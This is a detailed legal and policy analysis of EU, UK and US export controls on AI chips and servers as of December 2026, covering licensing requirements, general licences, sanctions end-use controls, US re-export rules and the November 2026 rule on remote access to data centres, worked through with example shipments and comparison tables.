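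Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a dealer in Belfast and a dealer in Birmingham each sell a used server with eight A100s to a company in Brazil.

In Belfast the EU list applies. The A100 is in the new band, so 4A507 covers the server and the dealer needs a licence.

The limit in Birmingham is still 6,000, and the A100 is below it. The dealer must then check the general entry, 4A003.b. Each A100 performs up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second (teraFLOPS), so eight perform up to 156 teraFLOPS, or 46.8 WT at the lower weight of 0.3. The server's ordinary processors add a little more, but not enough to reach the threshold of 70 WT. The higher weight would give 140.4 WT and put the server on the list, but the lower weight is the better reading for NVIDIA's GPUs. The dealer therefore probably needs no licence unless a catch-all control applies.

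The answer would change for a larger machine that NVIDIA also offered, with 16 A100s joined through NVLink. If the A100s count together, they score 93.6 WT even at the lower weight, and 4A003.b covers the computer in both cities. The old 64-bit measure then covers an AI server that Great Britain's AI-specific entry does not.

The Export Control Joint Unit decides applications from both cities, so its officials may have to consider whether a server can safely leave Belfast while an identical one leaves Birmingham without their review. The difference gives the Belfast dealer a reason to send the server to Birmingham first and sell it from there. Whether that would be lawful depends on the rules for moving goods within the UK and on who the exporter is, and a dealer who chose the route to avoid a licence would take a considerable risk.

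On 12 October 2026 the Export Control Joint Unit announced that it was temporarily pausing its Control List Classification Service, which advises companies on whether a product is on the UK's control list.

### Listing first or following the EU

British law lets ministers change export controls quickly. SI 2025/1197 brought a new list into force on 16 December 2025, six days after a parliamentary committee considered the instrument. It was a "made negative" instrument, which ministers sign into law and Parliament can then annul. The UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025* (2025), a record of the instrument's passage, shows that the procedure ended on 12 January 2026, almost four weeks after the list took effect.

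The UK used this freedom well in one respect. From April 2024 it had an entry for the H100 and its successors, when most EU exporters probably had only the general entries to consider. But acting early left an obvious gap in the text, and British companies needed licences that their competitors in France or Germany may not have needed. The licensing burden was small if few British companies exported such chips.

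The UK has more reason to align with the EU than it would if it had one export control list. If Great Britain sets its own limits in its Annex I, a company with offices in Belfast and Birmingham has to classify every product twice, and buyers can look for whichever place is easier to export from. But these problems still arise if Great Britain follows the EU late. In 2025 the British change came 31 days after the EU's. In 2026 the Commission adopted its list on 14 September, so British officials could read the text more than two months before it applied in Northern Ireland. They had some reason to wait, since the European Parliament or the Council could still have objected, but ministers could have made matching regulations that took effect on the same day.

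The UK could introduce the next chip limit before the EU does without treating Northern Ireland and Great Britain differently. Ministers can put a new item in Schedule 3, which applies throughout the UK, and move it to Great Britain's Annex I when the EU adopts an equivalent entry. This is roughly what happened to PL9013.a.4, whether or not anyone planned it.

The argument for going first does not apply to the 2026 band, because the EU and the United States already list these chips. Waiting only leaves a gap in Great Britain's own list, although companies may value the extra time to prepare. The affected products include the Bow processor from Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol. Graphcore advertised 350 teraFLOPS at 16 bits for the Bow, which gives a TPP of 5,600. Its main die is about 823 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 6.8. On those figures, the Bow is listed for exports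 from Northern Ireland but not yet for exports from Great Britain.

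## When a listed chip needs a licence, and when an unlisted one does

A company in Belfast can sell the Bow processor abroad, but because the EU has listed the chip, the exporter needs a licence. Governments have published general licences for sales to friendly countries. The company can ship to France without a licence and to Japan under a general one, but it has to apply and wait for a decision before selling to Brazil. An unlisted chip can normally go to any country that is not under sanctions, unless officials are worried about the buyer or the use.

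### Listed chips going to EU countries and close partners

Almost everything on Annex I can move between member states without a licence. The exceptions are in Annex IV, a much shorter list of very sensitive items that need a licence even within the EU. In the 2021 EU text, Annex IV covers stealth materials, detonators, underwater listening equipment, code-breaking equipment and rocket technology, but no AI chips or general-purpose computers. A German dealer can therefore sell H200 servers to a data centre in Finland without a licence, but the contract or invoice must state that the servers are subject to control if they leave the EU.

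Exporters can use a general licence called EU001 for sales to the EU's closest partners: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States. It applies to every item in Annex I except those listed in Section I of Annex II, which include uranium, pathogens, some rocket parts and everything in Annex IV. No AI chip or computer entry is on that list.

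EU001 has covered 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 since they took effect, because the European Commission's 2025 act replaced Annex I without changing the exclusion list. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* gives the same interpretation, and National Law Review reports that EU001 remains available under the November 2026 list. Article 17 also lets the Commission remove items from the EU's general licences, so it could have excluded AI chips from EU001.

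An exporter using EU001 has to declare that to customs and notify the national authority of the first use, normally within 30 days. EU001 cannot be used if the goods are going to a customs-free zone or free warehouse, or if the exporter knows, or has been told by the authority, that the buyer intends one of the uses in Article 4, such as work on nuclear weapons.

The EU's general licences for certain chemicals, for technology shared within a company group and for encryption all exclude goods that the exporter knows will be sent on to an ineligible country. EU001 has no such clause. Even so, a German exporter who knew from the start that a server was bound for Shenzhen could hardly describe the sale as an export to Japan. If the Japanese buyer instead decides a year later to resell the server, the exporter has not broken any condition of EU001.

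Few of the other EU general licences help with AI hardware. EU002 covers South Korea, Turkey, Argentina and South Africa, but only for a short list of items, which includes some older chip entries and omits 3A501. EU003 covers equipment that comes back to the EU for repair or replacement, and its destinations include China. If a Chinese customer sends a licensed H200 server to Germany for repair, the German company can return it without a new licence within five years of the original one, if the server's characteristics have not changed. The company can also send a replacement, but only of the same quality and number, so the customer cannot use a repair to get a faster machine.

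EU007 covers transfers of software and technology within a company group. A German-owned chip designer could use it to send the production drawings of a listed chip to a wholly owned subsidiary in India or Singapore, but not to one in China. It would need an individual or global licence to send the chip itself. The subsidiary may use the drawings only for the group's commercial product development and must delete them when that work ends.

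### When a national authority has to decide

An exporter usually needs an individual or global licence to send a listed chip to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or China. In Germany, exporters apply to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). A large project authorisation, which normally lasts up to four years, would suit a supplier fitting out a data centre in stages. Member states may also publish their own general licences, so a careful exporter checks those before applying. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) collects them along with other national measures.

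Other member states can influence the decision. If a German company wants to sell a server stored in a Dutch warehouse to the UAE, BAFA must consult the Dutch authority, which normally has ten working days to object. An objection binds BAFA. Even a member state with no connection to the goods can ask BAFA to refuse the licence if the export might harm its essential security interests, but BAFA only has to discuss that request. EU law sets no common deadline for deciding applications.

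The Regulation contains no presumption for or against a particular country. Under Article 15, authorities must consider all relevant matters, including those in Common Position 2008/944, the EU's rules for arms exports. These rules cover human rights in the buyer's country, regional peace, the security of member states and their allies, and the risk that the goods will end up with someone else. For an H200 server, officials would probably want to know who owns the data centre, who rents time on it and whether the buyer has resold hardware before. BAFA could approve a server for a Chinese carmaker and refuse an identical one for a university that works for the Chinese military.

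An authority that refuses a licence must inform the other member states and the Commission, and must review the refusal within three years. Another member state must consult that authority before approving an "essentially identical" transaction, but the term covers only sales to the same end-user or consignee. If Germany refuses a licence for H200 servers to one company in Shanghai, France does not have to consult Germany before licensing the same servers for another company there.

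### The British open general licence of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the Export Control Joint Unit announced a single open general licence for dual-use items. According to National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026), it merges one licence for EU member states with another for Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. It also adds South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories.

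The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) does not exclude AI chips. It covers all of Annex I except one nuclear entry, the entries in an exclusion list called Annex IIg and, for exports to Singapore and South Korea, ten further entries. Those ten include body armour, intrusion software, code-breaking equipment and some cameras, but not 3A501, 4A507 or 4A003. Annex IIg, as it stands in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), is almost the same as the EU's exclusion list and names no AI chip or computer entry either.

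An English company can therefore send an H200 server to Singapore without seeking permission for that sale, while a German company has to apply. The English company must register before first using the licence, put the licence reference on the customs declaration and keep records for at least four years after the end of the year of export. It cannot use the licence if it knows that the server's final destination is outside the permitted countries and that nobody will process the server on the way, unless another licence covers the whole journey.

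The UK government chose the new destinations after reviewing its past licensing decisions and finding that officials consistently approved exports to them. This is weak evidence about AI chips because the review can hardly have included many AI chip cases. The UK had listed these chips for little more than two years by June 2026, and British companies probably exported few. National Law Review adds that Singapore, Chile and Uruguay belong to none of the four main export control regimes, although Singapore has its own strict controls.

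Exporters using the licence must also report when they sell certain sensitive items to Singapore and four other countries outside Wassenaar. These items are the ones on Wassenaar's 2023 sensitive lists, which have no AI chip entry because Wassenaar never agreed one. A company that sent a thousand bare H200 chips to Singapore would therefore not have to report them under this condition. To count such chips, officials would have to check customs declarations or audit the exporter.

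The open general licence can cover AI chips only because ministers moved them from Schedule 3 to Annex I in December 2025, as the Export Control Joint Unit's notice describes. The licence does not cover items in Schedule 3. If ministers again used that schedule to list a new chip before the EU did, exporters would need another licence to send it even to Japan, unless the government also widened the open general licence.

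A company in Belfast should be able to use the licence for a sale to Japan, because the licence has a separate legal basis and a separate exclusion list for Northern Ireland. For goods located in Northern Ireland, the licence refers to the EU's version of Annex I. National Law Review writes that the licence authorises exports from Great Britain only, which seems inconsistent with these provisions.

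The UAE and China are not on the list of destinations, so an exporter normally needs one of two licences to send a listed chip there. A Standard Individual Export Licence covers named goods and a named recipient, and an Open Individual Export Licence covers repeated shipments by one exporter. Officials apply the eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which resemble the EU's arms export criteria and appear in an annex to the UK government's annual report for 2025. For example, officials must refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that someone might use the goods for internal repression, and they must weigh the security of the UK and its allies and the risk of diversion.

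### Unlisted hardware and what the exporter knows

The H20 is below every limit in both lists, so an exporter of H20 servers does not need a licence on performance grounds. The exporter may still need one for another reason, depending largely on what officials have told it and what it knows about the customer.

The catch-all control in Article 4 of the EU Regulation applies to an unlisted chip if the authority has warned the exporter about a use the article covers, or if the exporter knows of one. Suspicion alone creates no duty under the Regulation, but Article 4 allows member states to require a licence from an exporter who has grounds for suspecting such a use. German and French exporters may therefore have different duties on the same facts.

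The part of Article 4 on weapons of mass destruction applies to any destination and to any use "in connection with" developing or making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could therefore cover an H20 server that a laboratory uses to simulate a warhead.

The part on military end-use is much narrower. It applies only if the buying or receiving country is under an arms embargo, and then only to building the item into military equipment, or to using production, test or analytical equipment or unfinished products to make such equipment. If an army in an embargoed country buys H20 servers to sort satellite images, it is neither putting them into a weapon nor using them to make one. An authority might argue that the servers are analytical equipment for developing weapons, but that would be hard to sustain if the army only wants to sort images.

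The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration by the heads of government in June 1989. Article 2 of the Regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The 1989 declaration probably does not meet that definition, so unlisted chips for the Chinese military would fall outside this part of Article 4. National authorities may take a different view, and a member state could use its Article 9 powers instead.

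The UK removed this doubt in May 2022, when it extended its military end-use control to China by name and widened the control to cover unlisted goods for use by the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country, or by anyone acting for them. The control therefore covers an H20 server that sorts images for the Chinese army, even though the server never becomes part of a weapon. The exemption for medical supplies, food, clothing and consumer goods might cover a gaming card from a shop, but not a rack of servers.

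Mondaq (2026) describes how the British weapons and military controls work in practice. The government tells the exporter of its concern, holds the goods at the border and requires a licence, which in many cases it does not grant. Presenting the goods at the border is not an offence, and the exporter can have them back by promising not to export them without a licence. An exporter with grounds for suspecting that its goods will be used for weapons of mass destruction needs a licence even if the government has not raised a concern, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that the suspicion is wrong.

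A German exporter may also need a licence because of another member state's national list, if BAFA has issued a warning. Global Sanctions reports that Finland's list covers GPUs and TPUs, so that is the one to check first. Whether it includes the H20 depends on the performance limits in the Finnish text.

### Sanctions lists with much lower limits

Exports to Russia are subject to a ban as well as a licence requirement. EU Regulation 833/2014 bans exports to Russia of everything on Annex I, with a few exceptions, so the data-centre chips that the EU listed on 20 November 2026 came under the ban the same day. The regulation also bans the goods in its own Annex VII, which has far lower limits.

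Annex VII covers computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance of 0.0128 WT or more, about one 5,500th of the limit in 4A003.b. A laptop processor with eight cores, each completing sixteen 64-bit operations per cycle at 3.5 gigahertz, performs 0.448 trillion operations per second. At the lower weight, that gives 0.13 WT, about ten times the Annex VII limit. One of the tests for processor chips is a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, which desktop processors exceeded around 1990.

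Adjusted Peak Performance is a poor measure of AI hardware, but this hardly matters when the limit for Russia is so low. Even the GPUs in a B300 server score more than 200 times that limit, and a server with TPU-type chips would exceed it through its ordinary processors alone.

A sanctions list applies the low limit to only one country. If the EU applied that limit to every country, a shop in Lyon would need a licence to post a laptop to Morocco. The EU has a similar list for Belarus in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 765/2006* (2025), and most of that list's definitions come from Annex I. British law bans exports of "restricted goods" to Russia or for use there, and the term includes many items that are not on any dual-use list.

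Governments could set a lower computing limit for China in the same way, but they would first have to agree to impose trade sanctions on China, which is a much larger political step than amending a control list. Neither the EU nor the UK has done so, and their performance limits are the same for China as for Brazil.

A limit for one country also gives buyers there a reason to order through another. A Russian buyer can ask a trader in Dubai to order the servers, and an exporter in Leeds may see only a sale to the UAE. Until sanctions end-use controls came into force on 13 May 2026, British officials who suspected this could warn the exporter, but the exporter could still decide to ship the goods if they were on no control list.

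According to Mondaq, the new British control applies to goods that fall under the sanctions rules but are not on the military list or in Annex I. Once the Secretary of State tells an exporter that such goods are or may be intended for Russia, the exporter may not ship them without a licence, even if the paperwork names another country. The exporter's own suspicions do not trigger this control, although knowingly supplying Russia remains illegal under the main ban. Similar rules apply to the other countries under British trade sanctions, including Iran, North Korea and Belarus.

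The Office for Trade Sanctions Implementation handles the licences and does not accept applications in advance. Many exporters will therefore first learn that they need a licence when Border Force detains their goods. Official guidance lists computer processing units and integrated circuits among the goods at higher risk of diversion. It also calls for extra checks on a narrower set of high-priority goods going to or through 13 countries, including the UAE and China.

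The EU adopted a comparable power in July 2025. Member states may require a licence for Annex VII goods going to any third country once they have informed the exporter that there is sufficient reason to suspect a Russian destination or user (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025, recital). The power is optional, so its effect depends on how actively each authority uses it.

These sanctions controls do not cover diversion to China, because China is not under the relevant sanctions. If officials in London learn that H20 servers for Dubai will go on to an ordinary Chinese internet company, they cannot use these controls to stop the sale.

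The British sanctions end-use control also leaves out listed chips, on the assumption that these already need a licence. But an H200 going to Singapore may be exported under the open general licence, without an official reviewing the sale first. If officials suspected that the buyer would pass the chips to Russia, they could not use the end-use control and would have to either suspend the exporter's right to use the open general licence or rely on the ban on exports for use in Russia.

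### Two servers and three destinations

The table below shows how these rules apply in December 2026 to a server with eight H200s and a server with eight H20s. In both examples, the buyer is civilian, the authorities have given no warning, and there is no other reason for control, such as encryption functions. American rules may require a separate licence for the same shipment.

The H200 server is on both lists under 4A507. It also exceeds the limit in 4A003.b, because its 64-bit performance is about the same as an H100 server's. The H20 server is on neither list. Press reports put the H20 at about 1 teraFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic, so eight of them score 2.4 WT at the lower weight and 7.2 WT at the higher one.

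| Shipment | From Germany | From England |
|---|---|---|
| H200 server to Japan | No application needed: EU001 covers it | No application needed: the open general licence covers it |
| H200 server to the UAE | Individual or global licence from BAFA, under the Article 15 criteria | Standard or open individual licence, under the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria |
| H200 server to China | As for the UAE; no automatic refusal | As for the UAE; no automatic refusal |
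| H20 server to Japan | No licence: below the limits in Annex I | No licence: below the limits in Annex I |
| H20 server to the UAE | No licence, unless BAFA warns of a use under Article 4 or diversion to Russia | No licence, unless officials warn of a weapons use or diversion to a sanctioned country |
| H20 server to China | As for the UAE; the military part of Article 4 probably does not apply | As for the UAE, and the military end-use control also applies if officials warn of a military user |

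Whether the H200 needs a licence depends mainly on the country, because exporters must apply for one for the UAE and China however harmless the buyer is. For the H20, the buyer matters much more. If the customer in China were a military research institute, the English exporter could need a licence under the 2022 rules, while the German exporter's position would depend on how BAFA reads "embargo" and whether it uses other powers.

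The UAE is under no arms embargo, so the military controls would not apply to unlisted servers for its armed forces. An H20 server for the UAE air force therefore needs no licence, even though a listed H200 server for a Dubai hospital does. The size of the order does not change this, although a very large order might prompt officials to look into the buyer and issue a warning.

The comparison between Germany and England changes with the destination. An exporter sending the H200 server to South Korea or Singapore must apply for a licence in Germany but can use the open general licence in England.

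### What licensing figures can show

The Export Control Joint Unit expects the new open general licence to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year, according to National Law Review. That estimate covers all dual-use items, with no separate figure for AI chips. Officials no longer decide separately on each export made under the general licence, so these exports do not appear in counts of individual licences granted or refused.

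Licensing figures are hard to compare over time because the lists change. The UK renumbered its chip entry in December 2025, and the EU entry applied for less than seven weeks of that year. The UK government's annual report for 2025 has a section on licensing data, but a total for all dual-use goods, or for one destination, doesn't show how officials treat AI chips. Assessing that would require figures for each entry, with refusals counted separately from applications that exporters withdrew, and customs data for chips exported under general licences.

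## What the United States controls beyond the chip itself

A dealer in Birmingham who sells a used A100 server to a company in Brazil probably needs no British licence. Since 19 November 2026, however, the sale has required a US licence unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. The sale is a "reexport" under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, even though the dealer is British and the chips were made in Taiwan and may never have been in the United States.

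### Goods that stay under American law

A German export licence authorises an item to leave the EU. Under US law, anyone who later moves a covered item from one foreign country to another, or passes it to a new user in the same country, may also need a licence from BIS.

Few AI chips come from American factories, so BIS relies on its foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US controls to a product made abroad if the maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. Advanced chip factories generally use American tools, so in practice the rule covers almost any chip above the limits in 3A090, whoever designed it. The chip remains covered when a foreign company builds it into a board or server, as National Law Review explains.

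In 2023 the rule for AI chips applied only to particular countries and companies. BIS later extended it to the whole world, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS kept this extension in November 2026. The sale of a covered chip does not automatically need a licence, but BIS can start requiring one for any country or use by amending its own rules, as it did for Brazil.

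Neither the EU nor the UK has an equivalent of US re-export controls. A Japanese company that resells a server it bought from Germany needs no German licence. The EU Regulation uses "re-export" for non-EU goods that leave the EU again, for example after storage in a customs warehouse. The nearest European control applies to brokers, who may need a licence to arrange a sale between two countries outside the EU. It applies only if the broker is in the EU, regardless of where the goods came from, and covers only the weapons and military uses in the catch-all rules.

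China objects to the American approach. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction".

### Licences that depend on the country

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the group determines whether chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090 need a licence. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists the countries covered by the October 2023 rules, including Afghanistan, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Zimbabwe. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), licences were required for about 40 countries before November 2026 and are now required for about 45.

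The five additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted to China. A supplier needs no licence for these five countries if the final recipient or user is American or has an American ultimate parent. Instead, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report naming the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and their ultimate parents. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) lists the possible consequences, including import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

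The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was already on the 2023 list, although some law firms describe the requirement for it as new. BIS gave the country more favourable treatment in July 2026, and the November rule keeps most of it. Shipments generally need a licence, which BIS expects to grant, but they need none if BIS has already approved the recipient and every user.

The following table shows how these rules apply to an H200 chip in December 2026, before accounting for who owns the buyer or who will use the chip remotely.

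| Destination | Does an H200 need a US licence? | How BIS decides |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case, if the sale meets the conditions of January 2026; otherwise it presumes refusal |
| Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | It presumes refusal |
| Egypt and most other countries on the older list | Yes | It presumes approval |
| UAE | Yes, except for fully pre-approved transactions | It presumes approval |
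| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or user is American and the supplier reports the sale | Case by case |
| Germany, the UK, Japan, Mexico | No | Not applicable |

The EU and UK also take the destination into account, but by default they require a licence for every foreign country and then exempt friendly ones through general licences. A German company therefore has to apply for a licence before it sends an H200 to Mexico, although the American destination rule doesn't require one. Neither the EU nor the UK has a rule that presumes approval for one group of countries and refusal for another, or one that exempts a buyer in Malaysia because its parent company is American.

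UK and US rules now differ on exports to Singapore. The UK's open general licence covers an H200 server going there, but the exporter also needs a US licence if the buyer isn't American-owned.

### Companies with a parent in China

Since November 2023, BIS has also required a licence for advanced chips going to any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). Without this requirement, a Chinese company could avoid the destination-based rules by buying chips through a subsidiary in a country to which exports need no licence.

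Suppose a Chinese carmaker's research office in Munich wants to buy ten H200 servers from a dealer in Hamburg. The sale needs a US licence because the office's parent company is in China, but it needs no EU licence because the servers stay in Germany. If the office were in Tokyo, the sale would be an export, but the dealer could use EU001, which applies regardless of who owns the buyer.

Officials in Europe can also consider ownership when they decide on an individual licence or apply the British military end-use control, but they have to examine the particular buyer. The American rule applies to private Chinese companies with no military ties as well as to suppliers of the Chinese army.

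The headquarters rule can affect sales within the EU. Mondaq's 2023 list of Group D:5 includes Cyprus, an EU member state, but its list of destinations that needed a licence leaves Cyprus out. By those lists, a dealer could send a chip to Cyprus without a licence unless the buyer was a company headquartered there. Mondaq listed 23 members of the group and National Law Review recently counted 22, so a seller would have to check whether Cyprus is still in the group.

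### Duties on foundries and packagers

A company that cannot buy a foreign AI chip can try to design its own and pay a foundry, or chip factory, in another country to make it. The foundry etches the circuits, and a packaging company often assembles and tests the finished chip. Neither necessarily knows how fast the chip will run or who will buy it, so they may be unable to tell whether it exceeds the limits in 3A090.

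The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this uncertainty in January 2025 by making foundries and packagers presume the worst. They had to treat a logic chip from an advanced production line as a data-centre chip under 3A090.a unless they could rebut the presumption. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), any one of three routes was enough:

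- the designer was "approved" or "authorised";
- the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and verified its transistor count;
- an approved packaging company verified the count.

The transistor count is useful because a packager can check it without knowing how the designer plans to sell the chip, and a chip with few transistors is unlikely to be a powerful accelerator.

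In November 2026 BIS closed the two routes based on transistor counts to designers that are located, or have a parent, in the older risk groups or the five newly listed countries. It also began requiring a licence for chips under 3A090.a whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the foundry or packager sends them. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied country groups can become authorised. Holland & Knight point out that this excludes Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

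The EU and the UK have no comparable duties. A foundry in Dresden that makes an advanced chip for a Chinese designer must establish whether the chip is on the list, as any exporter must, and needs a licence to send a listed chip to China. But the EU rules do not require the foundry to presume that an unknown chip is listed, and there is no register of trusted designers. If the designer wanted a listed chip delivered to a data centre in Japan, the foundry could use EU001. The American rule could still apply to that delivery, because the foundry would probably be using American technology.

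### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to combine these controls into a single worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers.

A licence exception removed most of the requirement for the top tier. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 foreign members of this tier, including the UK and ten EU states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 EU states, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were not listed. BIS would have presumed approval for middle-tier countries only up to a national cap. Embargoed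 countries faced a presumption of refusal.

The Diffusion Rule's tiers would have divided the EU's single market. EU law lets a German dealer sell an H100 server to Poland as freely as to France, but the rule would have treated the sale to Poland as a re-export into a lower tier. The dealer might then have needed American permission or an exception for small orders, which allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Operators of large data centres could have applied for a general authorisation, but American operators would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

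The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published. The EU and UK lists have no specific entry for model weights.

None of this took full effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would rescind it, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed the tiers, the caps and the entry for model weights. Worldwide licensing and controls on model weights are therefore not current American policy. But BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule's changes, such as the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips, and it is now addressing the Diffusion Rule's concern with data centres by another method.

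### Why BIS turned to rented computing power

US export controls used to treat renting a chip differently from buying one. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

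That distinction became much more important after the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there rented capacity to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These are projections, and nobody outside the rental companies can easily tell who uses their chips.

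### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The new Section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. A company's nationality again depends on where its headquarters or ultimate parent is located.

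An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the threshold of 12 million with 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. It needs only 223 of the newer B300s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, had about 2.7 times the threshold.

The limit applies to computing speed, not to the total amount of computing a customer does. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a year without crossing it. A training run that took two months on 2,048 chips would still be possible on 757, but it would take at least five months.

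BIS adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive at one data centre, or at several linked ones that share work as a single system. Four Chinese companies that each rent 200 H100s from the same centre therefore exceed the threshold together. But one Chinese company that rents 700 from each of three unconnected operators appears to stay below it, because each operator has its own total.

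A second test comes from the headquarters rule of 2023. That rule covers chips sent "for an entity" of the restricted kind, and BIS now says that this includes a case where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. The 50% test has no minimum size, so the two tests catch different data centres:

| Data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP? | One company over 50%? |
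|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 60, to one company | No | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s | 800, to four companies equally | Yes | No |
| Two linked sites with 2,000 H100s each | 400 at each site, to different companies | Yes | No |
| 5,000 H100s | 700, to one company | No | No |

If the answer to either question is yes, a supplier that knows the facts needs a licence before it sends more of these chips to the data centre.

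"Knows" includes being aware of a high probability. BIS also expects suppliers to find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The chip seller therefore has to look into its customer's customers and their owners. Indirect use also counts. If a Brazilian company rents the chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the computing power is "for" the Shanghai company.

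The rule also applies after delivery, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a restricted use as a new transfer within the country. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. No general licence exception applies, but BIS decides each application on its merits, without a presumption of refusal.

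BIS exempted one use of computing power, "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power if it is only for these systems and the supplier reports this to BIS. The exemption excludes systems that produce text, images, audio, video or software, so a Chinese video app could use rented H100s to choose the next clip for its viewers but not to generate clips.

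The rule's wording does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review notes, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to H100s in Malaysia could therefore seek access to H100s in Virginia without coming under Section 744.24, though other American rules might still prevent the deal.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

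The rule is easiest to justify when a company ships new chips, because the goods cross a border and BIS has long required licences for goods based on their intended use.

The rule is harder to defend for chips that are already in place. When a Malaysian operator signs a new customer, no hardware moves, so BIS has to call the change of use a transfer in order to license it. WilmerHale add that the rule does not identify which prohibition existing operators would break by continuing without a licence, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. That support suggests BIS did not already have the authority, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have.

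A similar objection can be made to BIS's position that the 50% test has applied since 2023 and that companies that broke it should report themselves. This position can be reconciled with the old advisory opinions, because they concerned the rental service, while the 2023 rule concerns the shipment of hardware for somebody's benefit. But BIS never spelled out the 50% figure, and members of Congress were still describing remote access as a gap in the law in 2025. A data-centre company that read the opinions and rented out its chips had good reason to think it was acting lawfully.

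### Renting a server in Frankfurt or London

If an operator in Frankfurt rents 800 H100s to a company in Hangzhou that uses them to train a chatbot, the US rule applies, because 800 H100s exceed the threshold and the rule does not exempt Germany. Whether EU law requires a licence depends on whether the rental counts as an export, a transfer of software or technology, or technical assistance.

It is not an export of goods, because the servers stay in Frankfurt.

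The EU's definition of "export" also includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, or making it available electronically to people outside. An ordinary rental gives the customer in Hangzhou only processing time, which is neither software nor technology, and using an H100 remotely does not reveal how to build one. The operator would need a licence if it also sent controlled know-how or let the customer download listed software.

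Official European texts on the cloud also deal with a different problem, controlling the information stored there. The preamble to the EU Regulation mentions transmissions to a cloud, and British guidance discusses controlled technology that people abroad can open on a shared server. A company that keeps missile drawings on a server in London and lets an engineer in Hangzhou read them is exporting technology, however little computing power the server has.

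Whether the results of the calculations need an export licence depends on what they are. The customer can send a finished chatbot to Hangzhou without one, since no list entry covers its weights. But if the customer used the servers to design a listed AI chip, the design could be listed technology, and downloading it from Frankfurt would seem to be an export. The Regulation treats whoever decides on the transmission as the exporter. That would probably be the customer, who is in China and has little reason to apply to the German authorities for a licence, while the operator may not know what the files contain.

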